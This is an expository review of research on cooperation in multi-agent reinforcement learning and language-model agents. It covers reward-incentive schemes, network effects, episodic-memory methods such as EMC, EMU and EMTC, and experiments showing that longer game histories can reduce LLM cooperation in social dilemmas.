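Even familiar partners may stop cooperating if the rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, from January 2026, compares methods in which agents adjust their rewards according to how others are doing or pay and fine one another. In one of these, MATE, they exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then requires

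$$x \geq \max\left(P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right)$$

The study used $R=-1$, $P=-2$, $T=0$ and $S=-3$, so the threshold was 1, exactly the value of its tokens. If all the payoffs doubled, the dilemma would have the same structure, but the tokens would need to be worth 2.

The study's own method, DRIVE, bases payments on the differences between agents' rewards, so the payments grow and shrink with the payoffs. When one agent persistently exploits another, the payments in effect swap their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a lone defector would end up with −2 and a lone cooperator with 4, so cooperating would always be better. DRIVE therefore removes the dilemma just as sharing enough reward does, but without requiring the designer to choose a weight.

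The researchers tested the methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the coin-collecting game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training, with ten episodes per round. Rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, decayed to about 2% of it, rose in steps, or went up and down while shrinking.

| Method | What determines the incentives | Effect of changing rewards |
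|---|---|---|
| MATE | Fixed tokens | Less cooperation in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards |
| LIO | A function that each agent learns | Less cooperation except in four-agent Coins |
| Inequity aversion | Fixed weights on guilt and envy | Never better than ordinary learning in Coins |
| DRIVE | Differences between agents' rewards | Little change, apart from brief dips when rewards were close to zero |

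The token threshold explains why MATE struggled when rewards grew, but not why it also struggled when they shrank, since smaller payoffs need smaller tokens. The reward changes applied equally to all agents and, except briefly, left the payoffs in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that DRIVE can handle a change of scale, but not whether it can handle a change in the game itself. DRIVE also relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, and false reports could lead to unjustified penalties.

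### Who meets whom

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, August 2026) studied 32 learning agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent saw only its opponent's last action. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, so cooperating with a tit-for-tat player would earn more than defecting at any discount factor above 0.2, and the agents' was 0.99.

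Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three kinds. In the first kind, every pair of agents had the same chance of being linked. When that chance was above 20%, most networks ended in complete mutual defection. In the second kind, new agents tended to link to those that already had many links. Mutual defection never exceeded 60% of interactions when agents were more than three links apart on average, but it exceeded 80% in many networks where the average was below 2.5.

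One explanation is that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of player twice in a row, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor. This cannot explain the results from the third kind of network, in which the average number of neighbours was always four. The researchers created shortcuts in these networks by moving some links at random, and defection was more common in networks with shorter average distances. They suggest that defection spreads faster when agents are closer together. However, moving links also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so distance may not be the cause.

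In a further experiment, agents chose their partners from the whole population. Son and colleagues varied how many of each opponent's past actions agents saw (1, 5 or 10) and whether they also saw an identifying number. Without the identifying number, mutual cooperation reached similar levels at all three history lengths. With it, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions when agents saw only one past action, but was above 50% when they saw five or ten.

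The researchers explain that a defector only had to learn to exploit the one opponent it chose, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. This counts against the idea that recognising co-players is enough for cooperation. It does not show that episodic memory would be harmful, because the agents had no memory store for recording past encounters with each numbered co-player. They could link a number to an agent's behaviour only by slowly adjusting their weights.

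### Where better memory could help

Cooperation in these experiments broke down for four reasons: different random seeds, co-players that kept learning, unfamiliar partners, and altered payoffs or maps. Memory would help with some of these more than others.

If agents differ only in their random seeds, remembering one round can be enough to coordinate with a new partner. Suppose the agents in the corridor meet ten times in a row. With fixed habits, pairs from different runs average 5 points out of 10. If each agent instead repeats its last move after a success and picks a side at random after a collision, they collide only once on average and score about 9. But agents that have settled on a convention in self-play rarely collide, so they have little opportunity to learn this fallback. They need practice with mismatched partners more than they need a larger memory.

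When co-players keep learning, an agent's old memories of them can be misleading. If a co-player cooperated for 90 rounds and then defected for 10, an agent that averages over all 100 rounds will estimate a 90% chance of cooperation, even though the co-player now seems to have stopped cooperating. Memory is still useful if the agent gives more weight to recent events or can follow how the co-player is changing, as the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues did.

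An agent's private episodic memory holds no record of a new partner when they first meet. The memory can still help if the new partner resembles an earlier one or returns later, and recurrent state can help the agent adjust during the first game. But recurrent state alone is not enough, since all of the agents in DeepMind's 2021 experiments had it. Zhang and colleagues' agent had to learn what to look for by training with varied partners. Its cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task, which suggests that learning to anticipate a partner helped.

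Memories of how co-players behaved are least useful when the payoffs or the map change. Agents could detect changed payoffs from a record of recent rewards, and DRIVE's agents use a running average of this kind. But remembering past rewards does not restore a lost incentive to cooperate. If the temptation payoff in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 4 to 5, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation against grim trigger would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. An agent with a discount factor of 0.55 would then do better to defect, however much it remembered. On new maps, agents mainly need skills that transfer, and the best evidence so far supports training on varied maps, much as randomised arenas helped in hide-and-seek.

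Keeping a notebook did not reliably help any of the five vision-language models tested in *DuoCook* (2026) either. The models completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders across 20 kitchens. However, the same model controlled both cooks, so this did not test cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

### The comparison with people

Human conventions also fail between strangers. A driver used to keeping left is dangerous where everyone keeps right, and two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side and block each other. It would be unfair to expect an artificial agent to guess an arbitrary convention at the first attempt.

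Some agents also compare well with human partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. With the agent trained to handle a range of conventions using the CoMeDi method, they scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner.

But people usually recover from a mismatch with an agent. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, people learned during a game which route a self-play agent kept taking, then stayed out of its way. Critics of such agents object that the partner has to do all the adapting.

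A good average score doesn't fully answer this criticism, because an agent might follow one fixed policy that happens to suit most people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counts collisions per delivery in games with people, which measures coordination more directly. But an average over whole games still cannot show whether an agent improved as it gained experience with its partner.

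A better test would fix the agent's weights, pair it with unfamiliar partners who follow different conventions, and track its mistakes throughout each game. An agent that adapts should make fewer mistakes over the game, and its improvement could be compared with that of two human strangers. If the partner switched conventions halfway through, the agent should adjust again. Wiping its recurrent state should bring back some of the early mistakes. In a social dilemma, the agent should also stop cooperating if the partner began to exploit it, and resume cooperating if the partner did.

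## What episodic memory does in multi-agent learning systems

An episodic memory could let an agent carry what it learned about a partner from one game to the next. Several multi-agent systems already include what their designers call episodic memory, but most use it for another purpose.

In multi-agent learning systems, episodic memory serves episodic control, a training method that steers learning towards the best past returns. Reciprocity instead needs a record that an agent can consult during play to see how a particular co-player has behaved. Surveys use "episodic memory" for both. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) lists one of the training methods below under "episodic recall for exploration", while *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines episodic memory as the lasting storage of an agent's interactions across sessions.

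### How episodic control works

Na, Seo and Moon (2024), in *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace episodic control to a 2007 proposal by Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan, who modelled it on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. It has four steps:

1. **Encode.** The algorithm turns a situation $s$ into a short list of numbers, $x$.
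2. **Store.** After the episode, it works out the return $R$ that the agents collected from that situation onwards. If the memory already holds a similar situation, the algorithm keeps the higher of the two returns. If not, it adds a new entry.
3. **Retrieve.** When the algorithm later trains on a move that led to situation $s'$, it looks up the closest match to $s'$.
4. **Adjust.** It pulls the estimated value of the move towards the stored return.

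If $\hat{x}$ is the nearest code in memory and $\delta$ is the largest distance that counts as a match, the update rule for the stored return $H$ is

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} \max\{H(\hat{x}),\, R\} & \text{if } \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert < \delta \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then minimises

$$L = (y - Q)^2 + \lambda\,\big(r + \gamma H(x') - Q\big)^2$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of the move, $r$ is its immediate reward and $y$ is the ordinary training target, which relies on the network's own estimate of what follows. The second term adds the memory's target, with weight $\lambda$.

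Suppose the memory holds a return of 3 for some situation. If a new episode passes through a close match and collects 8 from there on, the entry rises to 8. If a later episode collects 2, the entry stays at 8. The algorithm now trains on an earlier move that earned no reward but led to this situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the memory's target for that move is 7.2. If the network values the situation at 2, the ordinary target is 1.8. The best compromise between the two targets is 2.3 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 4.5 if $\lambda$ is 1.

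Episodic memory speeds up learning because ordinary Q-learning passes a reward back only about one move per update, while the memory supplies the whole return at once. But the memory keeps only the best result, which may have been luck. A move that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise is worth 1 on average, but after 20 attempts there is an 88% chance that its stored value is 10.

### Three systems for training teams

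Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, were the first to use episodic control in multi-agent learning with deep neural networks. Their method, EMC, encodes the state of the whole game, including what individual agents cannot see, by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. EMC uses its episodic memory only in training, so in play each agent chooses actions from its own observations. It also has a curiosity reward, which is higher when a second network predicts the agents' Q-values badly.

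In one of its tests, two agents start on either side of a wall in an 11-by-12 grid and must reach their goals at the same moment. The team earns 10 if they do and loses 2 if one arrives alone. Untrained agents rarely arrive together, so they can easily learn to stay away from the goals. Staying away is a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists, and it is the kind of trap these methods are meant to avoid. Of the methods tested, only versions of EMC learned to reach the goals together.

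Zheng and colleagues also tested EMC on 17 battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Compared with four strong methods that had no episodic memory, EMC clearly performed best on up to six maps, did worse on three and tied for best on the rest. On the difficult Corridor map, agents without the curiosity reward never learned to win, while those without the memory learned more slowly. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the memory may cause problems in games with a lot of chance.

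Na and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Random codes do not group situations by how promising they are, so the algorithm can safely recall only near-identical ones. And if the best returns from early training belong to a local optimum, the memory keeps steering agents back to it. On the hardest StarCraft maps, EMC worked only when the weight on its memory was close to zero.

Their own method, EMU, learns its encoder. It trains one network to compress each situation and another to reconstruct the situation and predict its best return from the compressed code, which places situations with similar prospects close together. EMU also replaces the pull towards the stored return with a bonus for *desirable* situations, meaning those on a path that ended in complete success, such as a won battle or a goal. The bonus for reaching situation $s'$ is

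$$r^{p} = \gamma\,\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{visits}}}\,\Big(H(x') - \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\Big)$$

The fraction is the share of visits to the matching memory that were on a successful path, and the bracket is the best remembered return minus the network's current estimate. If the best return is 20, the estimate is 12 and three of four visits were successful, the bonus is $0.9 \times 0.75 \times 8 = 5.4$. If no visits were successful, the bonus is zero, however high the stored return. This matters in StarCraft because a team also earns reward for damaging enemies and can therefore score well in a battle it loses.

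In the two-goal grid, with curiosity switched off, ordinary episodic control sped up early learning but then often got stuck, while EMU did best. On the hardest StarCraft maps, going back to ordinary episodic control made results vary widely between random seeds. Replacing EMU's bonus with one for new situations did not help, and Na and colleagues suggest that finding a new situation does not alone improve coordination. EMU helps little before the first success, because no situation counts as desirable until then.

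EMTC, from June 2026, tries to correct false memories of success. Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that EMU's encoder could file a bad situation, such as being surrounded, among the successful ones, and the agents then received a bonus for getting into it. They trained the encoder to keep different situations further apart. They also added a check on whether the stored returns of successive situations fit together:

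$$\Delta = \lvert r + \gamma H(s') - H(s) \rvert, \qquad \beta = e^{-\Delta^2 / 2\tau^2}$$

EMTC multiplies EMU's bonus by $\beta$, and $\tau$ sets how strict the check is. Suppose a move earns nothing and leads to a situation with a stored return of 10, so the situation before it should be worth about 9. If the earlier situation's stored return is 9, the agents get the full bonus. If it is 5, $\Delta$ is 4, and with $\tau = 2$ they get only 14% of the bonus.

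On the Corridor map, six agents could win if one lured the enemies while the other five encircled them, but splitting into two groups of three always failed. The check left the bonus almost intact for the winning plan and nearly removed it for the three-three split. It also blocked most of the bonus early in training, when few memories were consistent, although its designers had meant it to be lenient at that stage. The memory may therefore have contributed little to early exploration.

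Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on StarCraft and on a football simulator where a team earns 1 for a goal and loses 1 for conceding. The table gives the percentage of test games won by versions built on QPLEX, a standard team-learning method without episodic memory:

| Method | Six units against eight | Corridor | Eight units against nine | Football, three attackers | Football, hard counterattack |
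|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | 7.8 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| EMU | 60.5 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 50.2 | 37.9 |
| EMTC | 75.0 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 62.6 |

If we include versions built on a second method, EMTC beat EMU by an average of about 17 percentage points on these three StarCraft maps (24 at most) and 28 in football. EMU did slightly worse than plain QPLEX on two of the maps, so a store of past successes does not always help.

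### Why these results say little about selfish agents

All three systems give every agent the same reward. The decoy in Corridor gains as much from the victory as the five agents behind it, so it has no incentive to avoid that role. Coordination is difficult, but no agent can gain by defecting. The memory entries also do not show how any particular teammate behaved.

The same update rule could make cooperation less likely among selfish agents. Suppose an agent plays ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against many co-players and stores only the best return from each strategy. If it always defects against one co-player who always cooperates, it records 40 for constant defection, while mutual cooperation returns only 20. That record stays at 40 even if every other co-player retaliates. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep separate records for different co-players and stop discarding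 lower returns.

### Foragers that copy each other's memories

In *High-Fidelity Social Learning via Shared Episodic Memories Enhances Collaborative Foraging*, Freire and Verschure (2024) studied agents that consult their memories during play and keep them from one episode to the next. Four agents searched an 11-by-15 grid for four pieces of fruit and carried them to a nest. Each agent saw only a 3-by-3 area and earned an individual reward of 1 for every piece it delivered.

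Each agent kept its most recent observations and actions in a short buffer. When it earned a reward, it saved the whole sequence in long-term memory. Later it looked for saved sequences that resembled its current situation and favoured the actions that had soon led to a reward. Agents could also copy whole sequences to other agents they could see, and they copied the most rewarding sequences most often.

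With exact copying, the group collected more fruit and divided it more evenly, and both effects grew as agents shared more often. When each element of a sequence had a 10% chance of being lost, sharing brought no benefit, which is unsurprising because a sequence of 20 elements would arrive intact only 12% of the time. Buffers of 10 steps were too short for the task, but buffers of 30 steps did no better than buffers of 20.

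Episodic memory clearly helped a group of individually rewarded agents in this study, but the agents did not choose to share their memories. The program copied them whenever the conditions allowed it. The memories recorded routes to fruit, not which agents had been helpful. Freire and Verschure caution that if resources were limited but renewable, exact copying might lead all the agents to overharvest the same places, and less accurate copying might be better.

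### When remembering others is useful

In *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) examine when agents in a group need memory. They point out that if one designer controls all the agents and each agent sees the whole state of the game, the best joint policy needs no memory, at least in theory. Memory becomes useful when an agent has to work out how other agents behave, or when teammates can communicate only in limited ways.

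They illustrate the first case with a car on a two-lane road behind another driver, who may be fast or slow and may change lanes rarely or often. Each step costs 1 and a crash costs 30. The table shows the average total reward of three hand-written policies:

| Policy | Slow driver who rarely changes lanes | Fast driver who often changes lanes | Equal mix of four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to overtake | −33.4 | −660.3 | −227.5 |
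| Always stay behind | −94.3 | −70.1 | −71.1 |
| Watch first, then choose | −33.3 | −70.9 | −57.3 |

Agents can learn to do this too. A recurrent network played repeated rock-paper-scissors against opponents with a different bias in each episode. Within a few hundred episodes, it learned to do as well as a program that counted the opponent's moves.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that teammates with an unrestricted communication channel can simply tell each other what they see. Teammates who have only a few symbols, can send only a few messages, or signal through their movements must remember earlier signals to make sense of later ones.

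Agents can also store information where researchers don't expect it. For example, an agent with no recurrent state has to reach one of four targets, which a teammate identifies with a sequence of two symbols, each A or B. The agent moves to position 4 if the first symbol is A and to position 5 if it is B, so when the second symbol arrives, it can use its position to recover the first. Removing an agent's recurrent state therefore doesn't guarantee that it has no memory. But this works only within an episode, because the agent's position is reset afterwards, as is everything the adaptive driver has learned about the car in front.

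### A memory for particular co-players

If an agent kept meeting the same few drivers, it could save time and avoid crashes by remembering each of them. Reciprocity requires a similar memory, which should record an event the first time it happens, link it to the co-player involved and retrieve it when that co-player returns, even many episodes later. The agent should give less weight to old records, because co-players change, and to records that may be wrong because it misread an action or the co-player made a mistake.

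One simple way to combine the records is to estimate the chance that co-player $i$ will cooperate as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{0.5 + \sum_k w_k c_k}{1 + \sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = (1 - 2\varepsilon_k)\, 2^{-a_k/100}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if record $k$ shows cooperation and 0 if it shows defection, $a_k$ is the record's age in episodes and $\varepsilon_k$ is the chance that it is wrong. A record loses half its weight every 100 episodes, and a record that is as likely to be wrong as right has no weight. With no records, the estimate is 0.5.

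Suppose an agent in episode 400 can play with Red, Green or Blue, and each of its records has a 5% chance of being wrong:

| Co-player | Records | Weights | Estimated chance of cooperating | Expected payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Defected in episode 300 | 0.45 | 0.34 | −0.62 |
| Green | Defected in 100, cooperated in 200 and 300 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Blue | None | None | 0.50 | 0 |

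The last column uses the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, where cooperating earns 2 if the co-player cooperates and −2 if it defects. If the agent intends to cooperate and can earn 0 by declining to play, it should play with Green and avoid Red. With Blue it expects to break even, though it would also gain a first record. (A public record could help here, if others had already met Blue.)

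If the agent learns that Green defected in episode 100 only in self-defence, it can drop that record, and its estimate for Green rises to 0.70. By contrast, a co-player that cooperated once and then always defected would keep its best score forever under episodic control's update rule.

The formula is only an illustration, and a trained network might combine the records differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* also lists problems any such design has to solve, including how to decide where one episode ends and the next begins, how strongly a recalled event should influence a decision, and what to keep as the store grows.

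The closest test of keeping separate records for each co-player is *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), in which 100 language-model agents moved around a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. For each neighbour, an agent's prompt listed up to three past encounters, with the time, both choices and the agent's payoff. The system kept these records when a neighbour moved away and showed them again if it came back. Cooperation fell from 90% with no records to 8% with three, so access to a co-player's past does not guarantee cooperation. The agents had no training in how to use the records, and the system did not give older ones less weight. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also varied how much history language models could see, but its agents faced the same opponents throughout, so they never had to recognise a returning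 one.

Researchers have tested most parts of such a memory separately:

| Part | Closest test | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Records that outlast an episode and need only one encounter | Ritter and colleagues' slot-machine agents | Learning agents that use them on co-players |
| Records filed by individual | Hishiki and colleagues' language-model agents | Agents that learn by reinforcement how to use them |
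| Less weight for old records | None (Zhou and colleagues suggest it for opponents that change) | Testing it, within or between episodes |
| Less weight for doubtful records | EMTC's consistency check, used only in training | Applying it to records of co-players' behaviour |

None of these experiments combined all the parts, and none gave such a store to self-interested learners in a social dilemma.

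### Why such a store is hard to train

In the earlier example, two agents meet in episode 12 and not again until episode 300. If one cooperates the first time and the other remembers and returns the favour, the benefit arrives 288 episodes later. Standard training counts only the rewards within an episode, so it gives the decision to cooperate no credit for that benefit.

Counting rewards across episodes is not enough. If each episode has ten rounds, the reward comes 288 episodes, or 2,880 rounds, later. A discount factor of 0.9 per round reduces it to effectively zero, and even 0.999 leaves only 6% of it. Rewards from the episodes in between would also obscure it. If an agent's total varies by about 10 points from one episode to the next, the sum over 288 episodes varies by about 170. The agent would have to average over roughly 1,800 such stretches to reduce the error to 4 points, the value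 of one act of cooperation by the co-player.

Designers can make part of the problem easier by fixing when the agent writes to the store, as Ritter and colleagues did. Their agents had to learn only how to use a saved state, and the benefit came in the same episode as the retrieval. Even this depended on a learned gate, which controlled how much of the saved state to add to the current one. When the researchers instead fed the saved state to the network as an extra input, performance fell to chance, probably because so many noisy numbers obscured the useful ones.

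The lever that went with each cue also changed regularly, so the network could not learn the answers in its weights. An experiment with co-players would need something similar, such as giving the co-players new names and habits from time to time. Otherwise the agents might succeed without using the memory store.

Another difficulty is that the network changes during training, so an internal state saved in episode 12 may represent something different by episode 300. EMU and EMTC avoid the equivalent problem by storing each original situation with its encoding and re-encoding it whenever the encoder changes. A store of encounters could likewise record what happened instead of the network's summary of it.

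An agent still gains nothing by cooperating until its co-players respond to what they remember. One possible approach is to begin training with some co-players that reliably return favours and meet the agent again after only one or two episodes, then gradually lengthen the gap. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents learned from delayed responses from co-players, but with no gap between games.

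## Whether longer memory makes agents cooperate more

The language-model agents of Hishiki and colleagues cooperated less when they could see more of their past encounters. If other agents behave the same way, giving them episodic memory could make cooperation worse. Theory suggests that longer memory should help in small groups, but people in laboratory experiments did best with a short memory. Language models have cooperated more with longer memory in some experiments and less in others.

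### Why longer memory should help

*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) studies a public-goods game. Each of $n$ players can contribute, at a cost $C$, to produce a benefit $B$ that all $n$ players share equally, including those that contributed nothing. With two players, $B = 1.2$ and $C = 1$, each gains 0.2 if both contribute, while a player that contributes nothing gains 0.6 if the other contributes. A strategy with a memory of $m$ rounds sets a player's probability of contributing based on how often the player and its opponents contributed in the previous $m$ rounds.

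They calculated what proportion of cooperative strategies could resist invasion by any strategy that does not sustain cooperation, and did the same for defecting strategies. In two-player games, longer memory made cooperative strategies more robust relative to defecting ones. A cooperator with a long memory can catch an opponent that cheats only occasionally and make the cheating unprofitable. Longer memory changes little for a defector, which could use it to punish the occasional cooperator but would have defected anyway.

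Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve in simulated populations of ten, starting from a memory of one round. When individuals played in pairs, memory grew and cooperators replaced defectors. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed in the majority. A player that does not contribute gains $C - B/n$, which is 0.4 with two players and 0.88 with ten, and even players with long memories have difficulty punishing it in a large group.

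*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* similarly reports that perfect memory of payoffs led to more cooperation than limited memory, especially when cooperation was very beneficial.

Like the folk theorem, these results do not show that learners will find the cooperative strategies. Stewart and Plotkin stress that longer memory increases the number of cooperative strategies that last but does not produce better strategies. Finding one also gets harder as memory grows. For two players, a strategy of this kind consists of 4 probabilities with a memory of one round and 121 with a memory of ten.

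### People did best with two rounds

Researchers can't easily change how much a person remembers. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Shuangmei Ma and colleagues dealt with this by making partners anonymous. They put 368 students into groups of eight, changed everyone's partner at random in each of 150 rounds, and showed each pair between zero and four of their most recent rounds together, depending on the group. The payoffs were those of Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma on a different scale.

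Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10% among players who saw no history. Among those who saw one to four rounds of history, it dipped at first and then rose above 50%. Over the last 70 rounds, players who saw two rounds cooperated most, at about 60%. This was significantly more than with no history or with four rounds, which is stronger evidence that four rounds is too many than that two is the best number.

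Ma and colleagues describe two opposing effects. A longer run of mutual cooperation made people less likely to betray a partner, but past defections influenced them more than past cooperation did. For two players who both cooperate conditionally, they model the chance of cooperating as

$$p = \left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^{\alpha L}\left(1 - \sigma^{L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the history length and $n$ is the number of those rounds in which the partner cooperated. The fitted values are $\alpha = 0.097$ and $\sigma = 0.30$. If the partner always cooperated, $p$ rises from 91% with two rounds to 99% with four. If it cooperated half the time, $p$ falls from 80% to 76%. Because Ma and colleagues fitted both parameters to the results of this experiment, the formula's agreement with the peak is weak evidence for their explanation. It also says little about histories much longer than four rounds.

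### Seven language models and up to 80 rounds of history

*The Memory Curse* (May 2026) tested much longer histories with seven open models, from Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) to GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion). Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that another round would follow with 99% probability, that the other player would see their choice, and that they should maximise their total long-run payoff. Each agent wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

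There were four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs were again Baker's on a different scale.
- **Public Goods Game.** Each of three players can keep a point or contribute it. A contributed point becomes 1.5 points, shared equally, so the contributor gets back only 0.5.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, and 2 points then pass from the higher claimant to the lower. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
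- **Trust Game.** Both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. One player can get 20 by exploiting the other, who then gets nothing. The other player would get only 6 by defecting against a cooperator, so it has no reason to.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in a selection of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
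|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods | 8 | 0 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 35 |

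Models usually needed some memory to cooperate reliably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time with one round of history, but most cooperated in about half the rounds or fewer without it. There were occasional exceptions in other games. For example, Gemma-3-12B needed two rounds of history in the Public Goods Game.

The researchers report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. They counted every combination that did not stay at or near full cooperation, including Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation hardly changed. But in 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from two rounds to 80, so the finding doesn't depend on borderline cases.

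Five of the ten unaffected combinations were in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in that game with any history but almost stopped cooperating in the Trust Game, so a model's resistance to long histories can depend on the game.

A fall in cooperation did not always reduce the agents' payoffs by much. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 89% cooperation with two rounds to 8% with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, apparently because its agents had settled on claiming 4 instead of 5. By contrast, the average payoff of GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 189 to 114, where constant mutual defection would have yielded 100.

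### Replacing the old records

The researchers' explanation is that one defection provokes another, and a long history keeps both visible to the agents for many rounds. But the models might just handle long prompts badly. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The last column below comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two rounds, both real.

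| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |

With all five models, agents cooperated more after seeing a long friendly history than after a short real one, so length alone cannot be the problem. The benefit shrank as the researchers put real rounds back. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 12% of the time.

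In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42% of rounds after an invented history of full cooperation but in only 3% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully after both.

This is good evidence that the contents of the records matter, but it isn't a method for designers to copy, because the agents' cooperation was based on events that never happened. They were playing against copies of themselves, and an agent that kept defecting could have exploited them indefinitely.

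### Pairing short and long memories

In another test, an agent that saw two rounds played the Trust Game against a copy of itself that saw 80. With all five models tested, the agent with the short history cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, it cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. Overall, these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both agents had short histories and more than pairs in which both had long ones.

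The first player always had the short history. Since the Trust Game gives its two players different payoffs, their roles may account for part of the gap.

The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history played with two that had long histories, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%. The researchers describe distrust as spreading from agents with long histories to the rest of the group. That description fits the GPT-OSS-20B results but not those for Llama-4-Scout-17B. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups in which every agent had a short history (83%).

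### Removing written reasoning

The researchers also told agents to give only their choice, without writing their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, for example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the Trust Game when it reasoned in writing and 100% when it did not. Across all 28 combinations at that history length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7.

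The exceptions suggest that written reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 7% of the time with written reasoning and 2% without it. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

Without written reasoning, some agents also seem to have stopped responding to the history. Five of the seven models then cooperated in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they saw no history. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the Public Goods Game, except when it saw exactly three rounds. An agent that always makes the same choice isn't affected by memories of defection, but it also can't reciprocate. Baker's test with scripted partners could have shown whether the agents were reciprocating or repeating the same choice out of habit.

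### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers counted words in about 378,000 samples of the agents' written reasoning. Longer histories hardly changed how often agents used words such as "risk" and "betray", but words such as "trust" and "mutual" became less common. With GPT-OSS-20B, their use fell by 57% as the history grew from two rounds to 80. In the combinations that stayed cooperative, agents also wrote more about the future. But agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about, so the change in wording could be a result of the collapse in cooperation.

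To test whether looking ahead makes a difference, the researchers further trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 samples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game. Another language model had helped choose them for their attention to long-term consequences, without regard to whether the agent cooperated. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation then changed as follows:

| Game | Before training | After training |
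|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public Goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |

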